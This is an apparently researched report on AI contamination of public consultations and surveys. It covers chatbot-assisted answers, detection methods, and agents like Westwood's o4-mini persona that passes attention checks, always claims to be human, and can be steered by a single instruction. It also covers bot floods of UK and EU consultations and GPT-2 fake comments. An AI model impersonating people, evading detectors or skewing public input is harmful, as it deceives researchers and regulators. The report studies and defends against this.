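A much higher figure for Prolific needs more caution. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Some answers plainly came from a chatbot, such as one containing "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The 2025 draft described "evidently LLM-mediated responses" in up to 45% of submissions, but the published version refers only to potential cases. The later wording is better because copying or pasting does not always indicate AI use. In the drone survey, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least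 once, but the stricter rules flagged only 23%. In the EPFL study, 89% of summaries involved pasting, about twice the highest estimate of AI use.

Few studies have measured AI use in surveys about moral or political values, or in surveys outside English-speaking countries. Xu and Malkin's survey on drones and privacy resembles a public-input process in that it asked for opinions on what companies should be allowed to do. But they recruited only in the United States and warn that people elsewhere may use AI differently. People who answer in a second language could well use it more.

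AI use also differs between groups. According to Zulkey, participants in the 2025 paper were more likely to report using AI if they were male, Black, Republican, college-educated or new to Prolific. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, stresses that this is a snapshot and may change. If the pattern holds in a public-input process, a sample could have the right number of Republicans, but their answers could be less likely than other people's to be in their own words.

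### More themes per answer, less variety between answers

Zhang, Xu and Alvero also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with text from language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. Zulkey reports that people used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' language was neutral and abstract. The researchers generated the AI answers themselves, so the comparison covers answers written entirely by a model. Someone who writes an angry answer and asks a chatbot to tidy it up might keep more of the anger.

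A developer might prefer the politer answers as training material, but they are a misleading record of what people think. Janet Xu gives the example of a workplace diversity survey in which everyone has used AI and says only nice things, so discrimination no longer appears to be a problem. A consultation on how a chatbot should talk about religion or immigration could hide real conflict in the same way.

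Xu and Malkin looked for homogenisation in real participants' answers. One question asked what drone operators should do with footage of people. Suspected AI users wrote a median of 31 words on four themes, compared with 12 words on one theme for everyone else. Yet the suspected AI users' answers were more alike. They averaged 0.54 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, against 0.35 for the rest. Only 11% of suspected AI users wanted their data deleted, compared with about 30% of other participants.

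The clearest difference came from a question with no right answer, which asked whom participants would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, and six of them chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants chose a scientist. That group preferred relatives, friends and performers such as Taylor Swift.

These comparisons are also very nearly comparisons between two platforms. The published figures imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from MTurk and 145 of the other 153 participants came from Prolific. The MTurk participants were younger and may have been less careful. Platform differences could therefore explain part of the difference over deletion, but they are a poor explanation for Alan Turing's popularity among the suspected AI users.

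Rilla and colleagues attribute homogenisation to models reproducing the dominant patterns in their training data, which over-represent Western, educated and rich societies. They suspect that telling a chatbot to adopt a certain standpoint makes mostly superficial changes to its answers. This matters for projects that compare countries, because an Indian participant who asks for help with wording might get an American way of putting things, which the dataset would then record as an Indian view.

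If people used chatbots to write their statements for a project like Collective Constitutional AI, which merged duplicates, the greatest loss would be the statements they might have written themselves. The "least scary" rule is in the public constitution because somebody thought of it. A chatbot asked to suggest a rule for AI would be much more likely to suggest fairness or honesty.

### What each method detects and misses

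Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used survey answers from before ChatGPT to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human answers as AI-written. They asked language models whether AI had written each open-ended answer in four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did best on the 2021 surveys, flagged an average of 6.2% of their answers, presumably all in error. It flagged 30.6% in the newer surveys, close to the baseline of about 30% in a later EPFL and Prolific experiment on summarising.

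The flagged share isn't the true share, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the AI-written answers that the detector misses. If the detector catches a share *s* of AI-written answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share *p* is:

p = (flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the false-alarm rate *f* is 6.2% and the detector catches every AI-written answer, the estimated share of AI-written answers, *p*, is 26%. If the detector catches only 60% of them, *p* rises to 45%. The false-alarm rate varied from 1% to 14% among the four old surveys, and nobody knows the rate in the new ones.

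GPT-4 did much worse and flagged 42% of the old answers on average. In a 2023 survey about energy, it flagged only 32%, so the formula would give a negative number of AI users. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 49% of the same answers.

Zhang, Katoh and Pei tried another method on six of the seven surveys. They had language models answer the survey questions, then looked for participants' answers that closely resembled the models' answers. At the strictest setting, this flagged 0.2% of the old answers and 2.1% of the new ones. Estimates for the same three recent surveys therefore range from 2% to 31% or more. The low figure probably covers only people who submitted a chatbot's answer almost unchanged, and the researchers had to guess roughly what those people had asked. One participant submitted a reply that began "I'd be glad to assist" and asked what the question was, evidently having forgotten to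 paste it in.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Whom it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Any use of AI, including advice on a vote | People who won't admit it | People who click at random |
| Keystroke and paste records | Text that came from outside the survey page | Retyped text and advice on a vote | People who draft in another program |
| Text classifier | Typical chatbot prose, even in old datasets | Short or heavily edited text | People whose own style resembles a chatbot's |

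How many people report using AI depends heavily on the question. People on Prolific were fairly willing to tell Zhang, Xu and Alvero about their general AI habits. Xu and Malkin instead asked about the survey that participants had just completed, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect anyone's pay. None of the 150 participants on Prolific admitted to using AI, although the paste records had flagged five of them. On MTurk, 39% said they had used it, but some of them may have been choosing answers at random.

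Keystroke records can preserve evidence that the final text lacks. One participant in the drone survey pasted a passage that included "Ask ChatGPT", the label of a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting, so no classifier could have found them in the final text. But organisers have to record keystrokes during the survey, whereas anyone can run a classifier on a published dataset years later.

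Results are also hard to interpret when a classifier finds no AI-written text. The 2026 paper *Generative Gap Filling* ran the detector Pangram on all 456 comments from a Prolific survey, and Pangram marked every one as fully human-written. This is encouraging, but the comments were optional, so anyone who wanted to save effort could leave the box empty instead of asking a chatbot.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) introduces a benchmark of AI-assisted survey answers and reports that AI use shows in patterns across a respondent's full set of answers as well as in single ones. Comparing each respondent's answers might work for Community Alignment, where many annotators completed dozens of conversations. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI wrote an average of roughly one short statement each, so there would be little text to compare.

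None of these percentages is a contamination rate. Keystrokes and classifiers can suggest that a model produced the words, but they can't show whose judgement the words express. Xu and Malkin counted grammar help and wholesale generation together because they couldn't tell them apart. Of the three methods, only self-report can separate them, and it suggests that much of the use is fairly harmless, though people have an obvious motive to describe their own use that way. Help with expression was the most common reason in the 2025 paper, and Xu and Malkin cite interviews with 17 study participants who used chatbots to polish their answers rather than create them.

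### Why free text is more exposed than a vote

*Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that simple bots could fill in multiple-choice questions, so the best practice for keeping them out was to ask people to justify their answers in their own words. Language models have removed that protection, and free text is now the part of a survey that people have most reason to delegate. The 2026 review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-rich tasks as highest risk and supervised or identity-vetted settings as lower risk.

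Voting on a statement takes less effort than asking a chatbot, since someone who reads "AI should be respectful" can press "agree" in a second. Ranking several long model answers is closer to the EPFL task, because it takes a lot of reading that a chatbot can do quickly. Saving time may not be the only motive. Suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They may have wanted to avoid thinking about the answer.

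People who delegate their writing to AI may also cast less reliable votes. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered that question correctly, so Xu and Malkin think some of these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The suspected AI users also answered six of nine opinion questions differently. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. The difference between the two platforms may again explain some of this, but the keystroke study, which used only Prolific, also found that flagged participants answered questionnaire scales less consistently. If an organiser deletes a suspicious statement but keeps its author's votes, some of those votes may still be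 unreliable.

The rules people propose for a constitution are therefore the contributions most exposed to AI writing. The closest equivalents in other projects are the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote themselves and the instructions for an AI in PRISM. In Community Alignment, participants' explanations are more exposed than their choices.

The effect of AI-written text depends on how developers use it. A reward model can be fitted to people's choices alone, so an AI-written explanation in a preference dataset may never influence training, as long as the person made the choice themselves. But developers who write a constitution from public input base its rules on the text, which is the part people are most tempted to have AI write.

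## Automated agents in online surveys: laboratory tests and field counts

Keystroke records and self-reports measure how many people consult a chatbot while answering a survey, but when an agent completes the survey, there may be no person answering at all. Laboratory tests show fairly clearly that an agent can pass as a respondent. Researchers disagree about how far to trust counts of agents in the samples that survey companies sell. All of this evidence comes from academic and commercial surveys, because none of the three alignment projects published a count of agents.

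### An agent that answers like a person

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an agent that fills in questionnaires as an invented person. For each run, he randomly drew a new persona's age, race, education, income, home state and party to resemble the US population. He ran each of the main experiments 300 times with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now much less capable than newer systems.

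Westwood tested the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks from published research. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts and got 18 of the 20 checks right every time. Community Alignment used different attention tests, but they would probably have stopped few agents like this one.

The agent also never claimed an impossible experience, such as having visited the moon, and always said it was human when asked. Its answers were consistent with one another. For example, the average monthly rent it reported rose from $591 for the poorest personas to $2,154 for the richest.

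Taken together, though, the answers were sometimes too neat. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, while 94% of those over 65 did. The agent's answers to a questionnaire about how much people enjoy thinking scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of consistency. Westwood didn't compare the agent with a large human sample and doesn't claim that it reproduces a real population's answers. A researcher reading one questionnaire would probably notice nothing odd, but several hundred of them would make young people look stereotypical.

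To save time, Westwood had the model generate most of these answers directly instead of through a live survey page. He separately documented complete runs on the survey software Qualtrics. The 99.8% therefore measures how good the answers were, not how often a survey company's checks on accounts and devices would have stopped the agent.

Westwood then tested whether a single added instruction could steer the agent's answers. Without one, the agent named China as America's main military rival in 86% of runs. When told to say nothing negative about China, it named China in 12% and Russia in 88%. The Republican candidate's share of the 2028 presidential vote rose from 38% with no instruction to 97% with an instruction to favour Republicans, and fell to 1% with one to favour Democrats.

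The personas' stated party membership hardly changed under these instructions, so a researcher checking the sample's make-up would have seen nothing wrong. Steered agents could fill the demographic quotas of a project like Collective Constitutional AI and still vote as a bloc.

An agent can also distort results when nobody instructs it to. Westwood used an agent to repeat an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike against a non-democracy than against a democracy. The difference in support was 34 percentage points among the agent's personas, compared with 9 points among people in an earlier study. The agent had usually guessed what the researchers expected to find, and its answers tended to match that expectation. In a similar experiment on welfare, it exaggerated the human result by only 3 points, so the size of the distortion varies a lot. Public-input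 projects usually tell participants what the exercise is for, and an agent might infer from this which rules the organisers would welcome.

Most people who send an agent to a survey probably just want the payment. Westwood estimated that a typical survey costs the agent's owner about five cents and pays $1.50. Alignment projects can pay much more. PRISM paid roughly £10.50 per person, though an agent would have had to hold several conversations to earn it.

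### Few agents outside Mechanical Turk

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, led the study *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). He and his colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, then looked for agents among the 5,200 respondents they recruited. They flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

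Retraction Watch reports that the study covered 13 companies, but the preprint lists 13 conditions from 10 platforms, so at least one platform must have supplied more than one group. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, also gives 10 platforms. Each group had 400 people, so a rate of 1% means four people. Retraction Watch reports only the 16% figure for MTurk. The lower figure may come from a second MTurk group or from a different way of counting.

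Prolific developed the main detector, and the researchers also used six behavioural indicators. In a pilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and an agent built by Prolific each completed the survey 25 times. The detector flagged all 125 of these runs and none of the 124 people who took the same survey.

Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses in the main study were low in consistency, comprehension and honesty. His team also ran three AI chatbots through the survey for comparison, and these did better than people on nearly every measure. The researchers concluded that most of the flagged responses probably came from older scripted bots, simple programs that click through a survey without understanding it. This is a sensible reading of the responses they caught. The comparison also supports Westwood's finding that a modern chatbot can give better survey answers than a typical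 person.

Gordon and his colleagues recruited people with high approval ratings, meaning that researchers had accepted their earlier work. A project that doesn't require high ratings might get more bots.

In the study, direct panels, where a company recruits and manages its own participants, gave better data than hybrid platforms, which did better than marketplaces that pass on participants from many suppliers. These differences in how carefully people answered were several times larger than the effect of agents or chatbot help. According to Bradley, a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. Prolific runs a direct panel, so this is also the result that most helps its sales.

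### A study of seven platforms with higher rates

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) got much higher numbers in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They developed tests that separated three AI agents from people whose identity they had verified, then gave the tests to respondents on seven platforms. According to the preprint, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. The preprint also reports that undetected agents can change a survey's results.

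The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives failure rates for three of the platforms: 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

Some of these people must have failed by mistake. The formula for correcting a flagged share gives a rough idea of how many agents remain, if the tests catch every agent:

| Platform | Failed the tests | Estimated agents if 2.4% of people fail by mistake | Estimated agents if 5% do |
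|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| CloudResearch | 10% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| MTurk | 40% | 39% | 37% |

The 2.4% comes from people tested in person, who probably paid more attention than people at home. If 5% of people at home fail by mistake, Prolific's rate is close to the 1% or less that Gordon and his colleagues found outside MTurk, and the two studies could agree about Prolific. But no plausible rate of mistakes explains MTurk's 40%.

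MTurk has a long history of responses that look automated and turn out to be human. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues studied MTurk respondents with a record of poor data between 2018 and 2023. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% used the Indian English name ("brinjal" for the eggplant). The researchers also interviewed suspected bots by video and found people, many with little English, who took American surveys for a living.

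Most of that research predates agents that can complete a survey, so it can't show who failed the tests in 2026. Moss writes in *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, on CloudResearch's blog, that workers like these have also begun to use language models for open-ended questions. A person who has a chatbot answer a test question might fail it as an agent would, so some of MTurk's 40% are probably people using chatbots, though nobody can say how many.

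CloudResearch's own count is far lower than 10%. *The Bots Have Arrived*, by Robinson, reports that the company had detected its first fully autonomous agents, which made up less than 0.1% of traffic. It had found none a few months earlier. Most were crude and easy to catch, but Robinson calls a handful "genuinely impressive". The figure is hard to compare with a failure rate among people who completed a survey, because the company counted only cases in which it was confident that no human was involved, and its traffic includes agents that tried to take a survey and failed.

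### The dispute over Westwood's evidence

Rothschild and colleagues, including Gordon, object that passing one questionnaire is much easier for an automated agent than avoiding removal from a managed panel. Litman makes the same point by comparing the panel to a bank vault and Westwood's survey to a piggy bank.

The companies are right that Westwood never put his agent into a panel, and he doesn't say otherwise. He writes that an attacker would have to obtain accounts and then be selected for a survey, and that he doesn't think agents dominate online panels. The companies accept his main result. Prolific says in *Authenticity checks*, a post about its detector, that he proved the capability exists. The disagreement is mostly about the word "existential" in his title and how urgently researchers should change their methods.

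A further objection from Rothschild and colleagues, that nobody can check Westwood's central claims because he withheld his code, is only partly true. In an October 2025 draft of his paper, Westwood says he posted the code for generating the answers and repeating the analyses, and held back only the scripts that submit answers to a survey automatically, to prevent misuse. Other researchers can therefore rerun the attention checks, but they can't try the complete agent against a panel's defences without his help, and that is the test Rothschild and colleagues most want to see.

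Rothschild and colleagues' criticism of a later article is harder to answer. In early 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick published a reply in *PNAS* to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, who had asked whether online behavioural research would share the fate of online surveys. According to its title, the reply offers empirical evidence that AI contamination is "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues say that Westwood and Frederick didn't provide the questionnaire, the sampling protocol or the analysis. They also see no sign that the pair used the established methods for preventing and detecting chatbot use before reporting how many responses they had flagged, and therefore think the rate is probably inflated. Their letter doesn't repeat the rate but describes it as one of presumed chatbot assistance. If that is correct, the reply is evidence about people using chatbots and doesn't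 show how common agents are.

Westwood, in turn, questions Gordon's count. He told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on it, that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome, and that nobody can verify the results because the company hasn't made its detector available to outside researchers.

Prolific had a considerable stake in the result, because a high count of agents on its own panel would have been bad for its business. It funded the study, two of the study's authors work at the company, and a third used to advise it. The other authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific hadn't paid them for their contributions. In February 2026, Prolific launched a commercial check for bots, and it promises to pay customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected.

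None of this makes the count wrong. The researchers had registered their plan, which gave them less freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, though it doesn't let anyone else test the detector. Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who studies survey data integrity and was not involved in the work, called it "rigorous".

The other participants have interests too. Four of the letter's five authors also helped write *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. In the letter, they worry about unnecessary damage to the reputation of sound survey methods. CloudResearch sells tools for detecting agents, so it benefits if customers believe that the threat is real and that its tools can stop it. Retraction Watch mentions no financial interest for Westwood, but his academic reputation is now tied to the warning. He also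 helped found the Polarization Research Lab, according to the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

Westwood and the companies keep their tools private for similar reasons. He doesn't want to give fraudsters a working agent, and Robinson says that describing CloudResearch's detection methods would help the people who build bots. Both concerns are reasonable, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from testing the agent against the detectors.

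### Why a count of known agents is a minimum

Even an honest company with a good detector can count only the agents it detects. Gordon and his colleagues detected all 125 agent runs in their pilot, but the runs came from only five systems, one of which Prolific had built itself. If they had been a random sample of all agents, the true detection rate would be at least 97.6%, with 95% confidence. An agent designed to avoid detection could behave very differently, and Prolific is unlikely to get a copy to test.

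If the detector never flags a person by mistake, the correction formula reduces to the flagged share divided by *s*, the share of agents that the detector catches. With 1% of respondents flagged, the true share of agents is 1% if the detector catches every agent, 2% if it catches half and 10% if it catches one in ten. The flagged share is therefore a lower bound. The flagged responses can't be used to work out *s*, because the agents that the detector misses are counted as people. This is true even if the flagged responses are crude, since a detector that missed the good agents would flag only the crude ones.

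False alarms could also make the counts too high. The detector flagged none of 124 people, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to a little over 2%. On a platform where it flagged four of 400 respondents, all four could have been human. On MTurk, it flagged at least 11%, so false alarms can't explain most of the flags there.

CloudResearch's tests have the same weakness, because they include only agents that the company's staff and partners thought of building. Moss writes that CloudResearch's system identifies every agent in the company's own trials and never flags a person by mistake. One team builds the agents, and another tries to catch them without knowing which responses came from agents. This is better than a test in which the second team knows the answers.

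A contest open to outsiders could give a better estimate of *s*. In *The Bot Olympics*, Paris (2026) presented plans in July for one that CloudResearch is organising with researchers at MIT, with $50,000 in prizes. Anyone may submit an agent. The judges would mix 500 runs of it with responses from 500 real people, and detection companies would try to separate them. MIT would score both the agents caught and the people wrongly flagged, and would publish the results. The presentation gives no detection rates. CloudResearch would have its own products in the contest, so it matters that MIT controls the scoring. People who make money from an undetected agent have little reason to enter it, so even this estimate might be too optimistic.

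### Evidence from the second half of 2026

*PNAS* published the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues on 15 October 2026, after it had circulated as a preprint. Other publications from these months use older data or measure something other than agents.

Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, published in August, compares three screening methods on the same respondents, using a November 2024 survey of 11,114 people. Trap questions would have removed 18% of them, an automated CloudResearch screen 48%, and a search for their names in voter records 64%. Many real people fail the last check because not every adult is registered to vote. The share of a sample labeled "fraudulent" therefore depends heavily on the screening method, and none of these percentages measures how many respondents were automated agents.

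In an appendix to the study, Pew explains that surveys anyone can join attract false respondents because people can sign up for as many as they like and collect a small reward each time. They can't do this when researchers pick names at random from a list of the whole population. False respondents also claim to be young or Hispanic more often than others do, perhaps because researchers are looking for these groups. Pew found in 2023 that errors for the two groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the population overall. A public-input project that sets quotas for hard-to-reach groups could likewise attract people who falsely claim to belong to them.

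The largest new dataset, reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026), comes from workers who used ChatGPT every week and donated their chat histories. Matching these histories to 712,930 submissions on one research platform showed AI assistance in about 1% of submissions, with no detectable increase over more than three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used AI assistance at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers were nearly always paid for assisted submissions, even when a study had prohibited AI.

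Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, where participants choose from fixed options, so chatbots are a problem for these questions as well as for free text. The platform's detector for AI-written text doesn't examine such answers. Votes on proposed rules and rankings of model answers may therefore be more exposed to chatbot use than one would expect for tasks that take only a few clicks.

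The chat histories are much weaker as evidence about agents. They leave out other companies' chatbots, and someone running fake accounts is unlikely to donate their chat records to a researcher. The 1% figure is good evidence about ordinary workers on one well-run platform, and a project that recruits there could reasonably plan around it.

A survey without a managed panel can fare much worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that researchers posted in September 2025 and planned to promote through professional networks and social media. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total rose to 2,334. After reviewing the responses, the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. They had no validated detector to confirm this, but foot patients alone are unlikely to explain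 such a large, sudden increase. The reassuring counts from managed panels don't apply to surveys like this one, or to the open feedback forms that OpenAI also uses.

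## False and AI-generated submissions to government consultations

Governments also collect opinions through open forms, and some contributors have far more at stake than a small payment, because a consultation can affect what a company may sell or what its customers pay. None of the evidence in this section comes from an alignment project, but it shows most clearly what happens when someone wants a particular result from public input.

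### A UK consultation with 90,835 automated responses

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about a ban on selling tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards and about new restrictions on vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them (76%) and analysed only the other 27,921. Of the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6% wanted restrictions, 18% did not and 2.4% did not know, according to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024).

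Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later published an analysis of the removed responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. El Litoral's *Cigarrillos electrónicos* reports that all but two of the removed responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

To work out what the raw total would have suggested, one also needs the number of accepted respondents who answered this question. The government's main report gives only percentages, and people could skip any question they liked. If all 27,921 answered it, then:

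raw support = (0.796 × 27,921) / (27,921 + 90,833) = 18.7%

Opposition would have been 80.7%, almost the reverse of the cleaned result. Raw support would have been at most 18.7%, because the bots would have made up an even larger share if fewer people had answered. If only half of them had, raw support would have been 10.6%. The missing number therefore affects only the size of the false majority.

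Several news reports called the senders "AI bots". IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that the researchers described what appears to be the first documented case of large-scale "AI interference" in a public health consultation. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) uses the phrase "automated interference", which fits the reported evidence better. The health department recognised the fraudulent responses because their data didn't match the path people take through the form. Many were duplicates, and they arrived at high frequency from a few internet addresses.

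TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reports that the bots only ticked multiple-choice options, so there was no text for a language model to write. IBTimes UK mentions duplicated wording, but copying a sentence doesn't take a language model either. The case looks like a mass submission by an old method, since a short script could have done all of this years before ChatGPT existed. Nothing in the reported evidence shows that a language model took part, though somebody may have used one to write the script.

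Maani and Gilmore could not establish who organised it. They saw a resemblance to earlier tobacco-industry campaigns, and El Litoral reports their example of a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging that drew more than 668,000 responses, nearly all from organised campaigns. The government's figures give some reason to doubt that the tobacco industry was responsible. Everyone had to declare any links to the industry, 307 respondents did so, and 64% of those who answered the question on disposable vapes favoured restrictions. But people who openly declare a link may not resemble someone who would run a bot, so the figures don't rule out the industry's involvement. The government didn't ask about links to the vaping industry, which had its own reasons to object to restrictions.

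Ministers probably never believed the false majority. On the day the consultation closed, the UK government announced "roughly 25,000 responses" in *Plans progressed to create a smokefree generation*, far below the raw total. Either officials had already set the bot responses aside or most of them arrived too late for the announcement. The government went ahead with the ban on disposable vapes, which took effect in June 2025.

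UA.News' *AI bots submitted 76% of responses on UK vape ban* reports that the health department has since said its controls worked. They worked against a bot that didn't move through the form as a person would and kept using the same few addresses, but a better program could avoid both mistakes. IBTimes UK also reports a warning that local councils and other bodies with few technical staff might not notice even a crude attempt.

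Removing the bots didn't make the remaining responses representative. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of individual respondents but 26% of the population, while people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population. The 79.6% figure measures support among people who chose to respond, and support among the public could be quite different.

### Disputed emails to a Californian air regulator

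The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for Orange County and large parts of three neighbouring counties, including Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma.

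Before the vote, the district received tens of thousands of emails opposing the rules. More than 20,000 of them came through CiviClick, a company that describes its product as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to public records cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

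The large number of messages made the district's staff suspicious, and its cybersecurity team contacted a small number of the named senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three might have forgotten after nearly a year.

Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000 messages. Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample of all the senders, the share who would deny writing could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because most of the people contacted never replied, and someone who had just discovered a letter in their name might be more likely to answer than someone who remembered sending one. The district said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

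The number of emails doesn't show whether they were genuine either. Clevinger had told a trade publication that the campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, 20,000 messages would require at most about 4% of them to write in, which is believable for a campaign about the price of a water heater.

AI's role is even less clear. CiviClick advertises "artificial intelligence message assistance" for writing customised letters, and the newspaper reported that the company's platform had generated the comments. After publication, Clevinger said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the tool. He added that the company uses AI in several places behind the scenes, such as helping clients write descriptions for their campaign pages. Citing confidentiality agreements, he declined to explain how the campaign had produced the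 messages or identified the people it contacted. Nobody outside the company can currently confirm or refute his account, so this is not a proven case of 20,000 AI-written comments.

The emails' influence on the vote is plausible but unproven. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, since an agenda item usually attracts fewer than half a dozen public comments. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, argued that they would raise the cost of household appliances. Klink says that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Their opposition could have swayed elected officials without the emails. Two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so even a small influence could have mattered.

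In a *Los Angeles Times* opinion piece, Mary Nichols, who chaired the state's air regulator for 17 years, calls all the submissions "fake comments" and says they seemingly worked. The evidence from five replies doesn't support calling them all fake. She has stronger evidence in a second Californian case, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* investigated. A group used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI, to send dozens of comments on clean-air rules in the Bay Area. Ten residents said they had not sent the messages in their names and called them forged. With ten denials among dozens of comments, forgetfulness is a much less likely explanation. Nichols also reports that some people in North Carolina knew nothing of the CiviClick emails sent in their names to support a gas pipeline.

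### The Idaho experiment of 2019

Max Weiss, then an undergraduate at Harvard, had shown years earlier that a language model could write comments of this kind. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes his experiment on a real consultation. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes, and the public could comment on a federal website.

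Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments from earlier Medicaid consultations, and had a program submit the comments it generated. Over four days in October 2019, the program submitted 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 the website received. Weiss stopped once he had passed half. The comments discussed issues such as the cost to the government and the number of people who might lose coverage, and some described invented personal experiences. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

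He also asked 108 people on Mechanical Turk to tell the machine-written comments from human ones. After practising on easier examples, they classified the machine-written comments correctly 49.6% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

The readers were paid crowd workers, and an official who had worked on Medicaid for years might have noticed more. The experiment also didn't test whether the comments would have changed anyone's decision. But GPT-2 was very weak by later standards. It often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, which matters little in a short comment. If people could not recognise its comments in 2019, they are unlikely to recognise a current model's by reading them.

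The machine-written comments also differed from one another. Duplication was one of the signs that helped identify the UK bots, and it is easy to avoid with a language model. Officials would then have to rely on how the responses arrived, which an organiser could also disguise.

### An industry tool that wrote citizens' comments

In 2026, the tobacco company Philip Morris used a language model for this purpose on a much larger scale, with real people sending the results. While the European Commission was consulting the public on stricter rules for tobacco and vapes, the company put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code to scan. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*, the code led to a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and could then write a first-person text for the user to send to the Commission.

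The EU tobacco consultation drew more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch journalism platform Pointer and the broadcaster NOS ran about 65,000 of the responses, from 15 countries, through the AI-text detector Pangram. Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation*, quotes Pointer's finding that AI had almost certainly written 35% of these entirely, and 71% of the 786 Dutch ones. Other accounts put the overall share at about 30%. DutchNews reports that people in the Netherlands submitted texts from the tool more than 700 times, but 71% of 786 is only about 560. Unless many people rewrote the text, one of these figures is probably wrong.

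Pangram can't identify which company's tool produced a text. In *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), the National Committee Against Smoking says nearly all the AI-written responses came from the Philip Morris tool, but it also accepts that some people used AI on their own initiative to express their views. The committee, a French anti-smoking association, is hardly neutral, but it is right to distinguish between these two uses of AI.

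The best evidence against the tool is how it worked. The committee reports that the tool offered users eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, it added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. A group of Dutch lung specialists complained that it helped opponents of the rules build an argument but offered supporters nothing.

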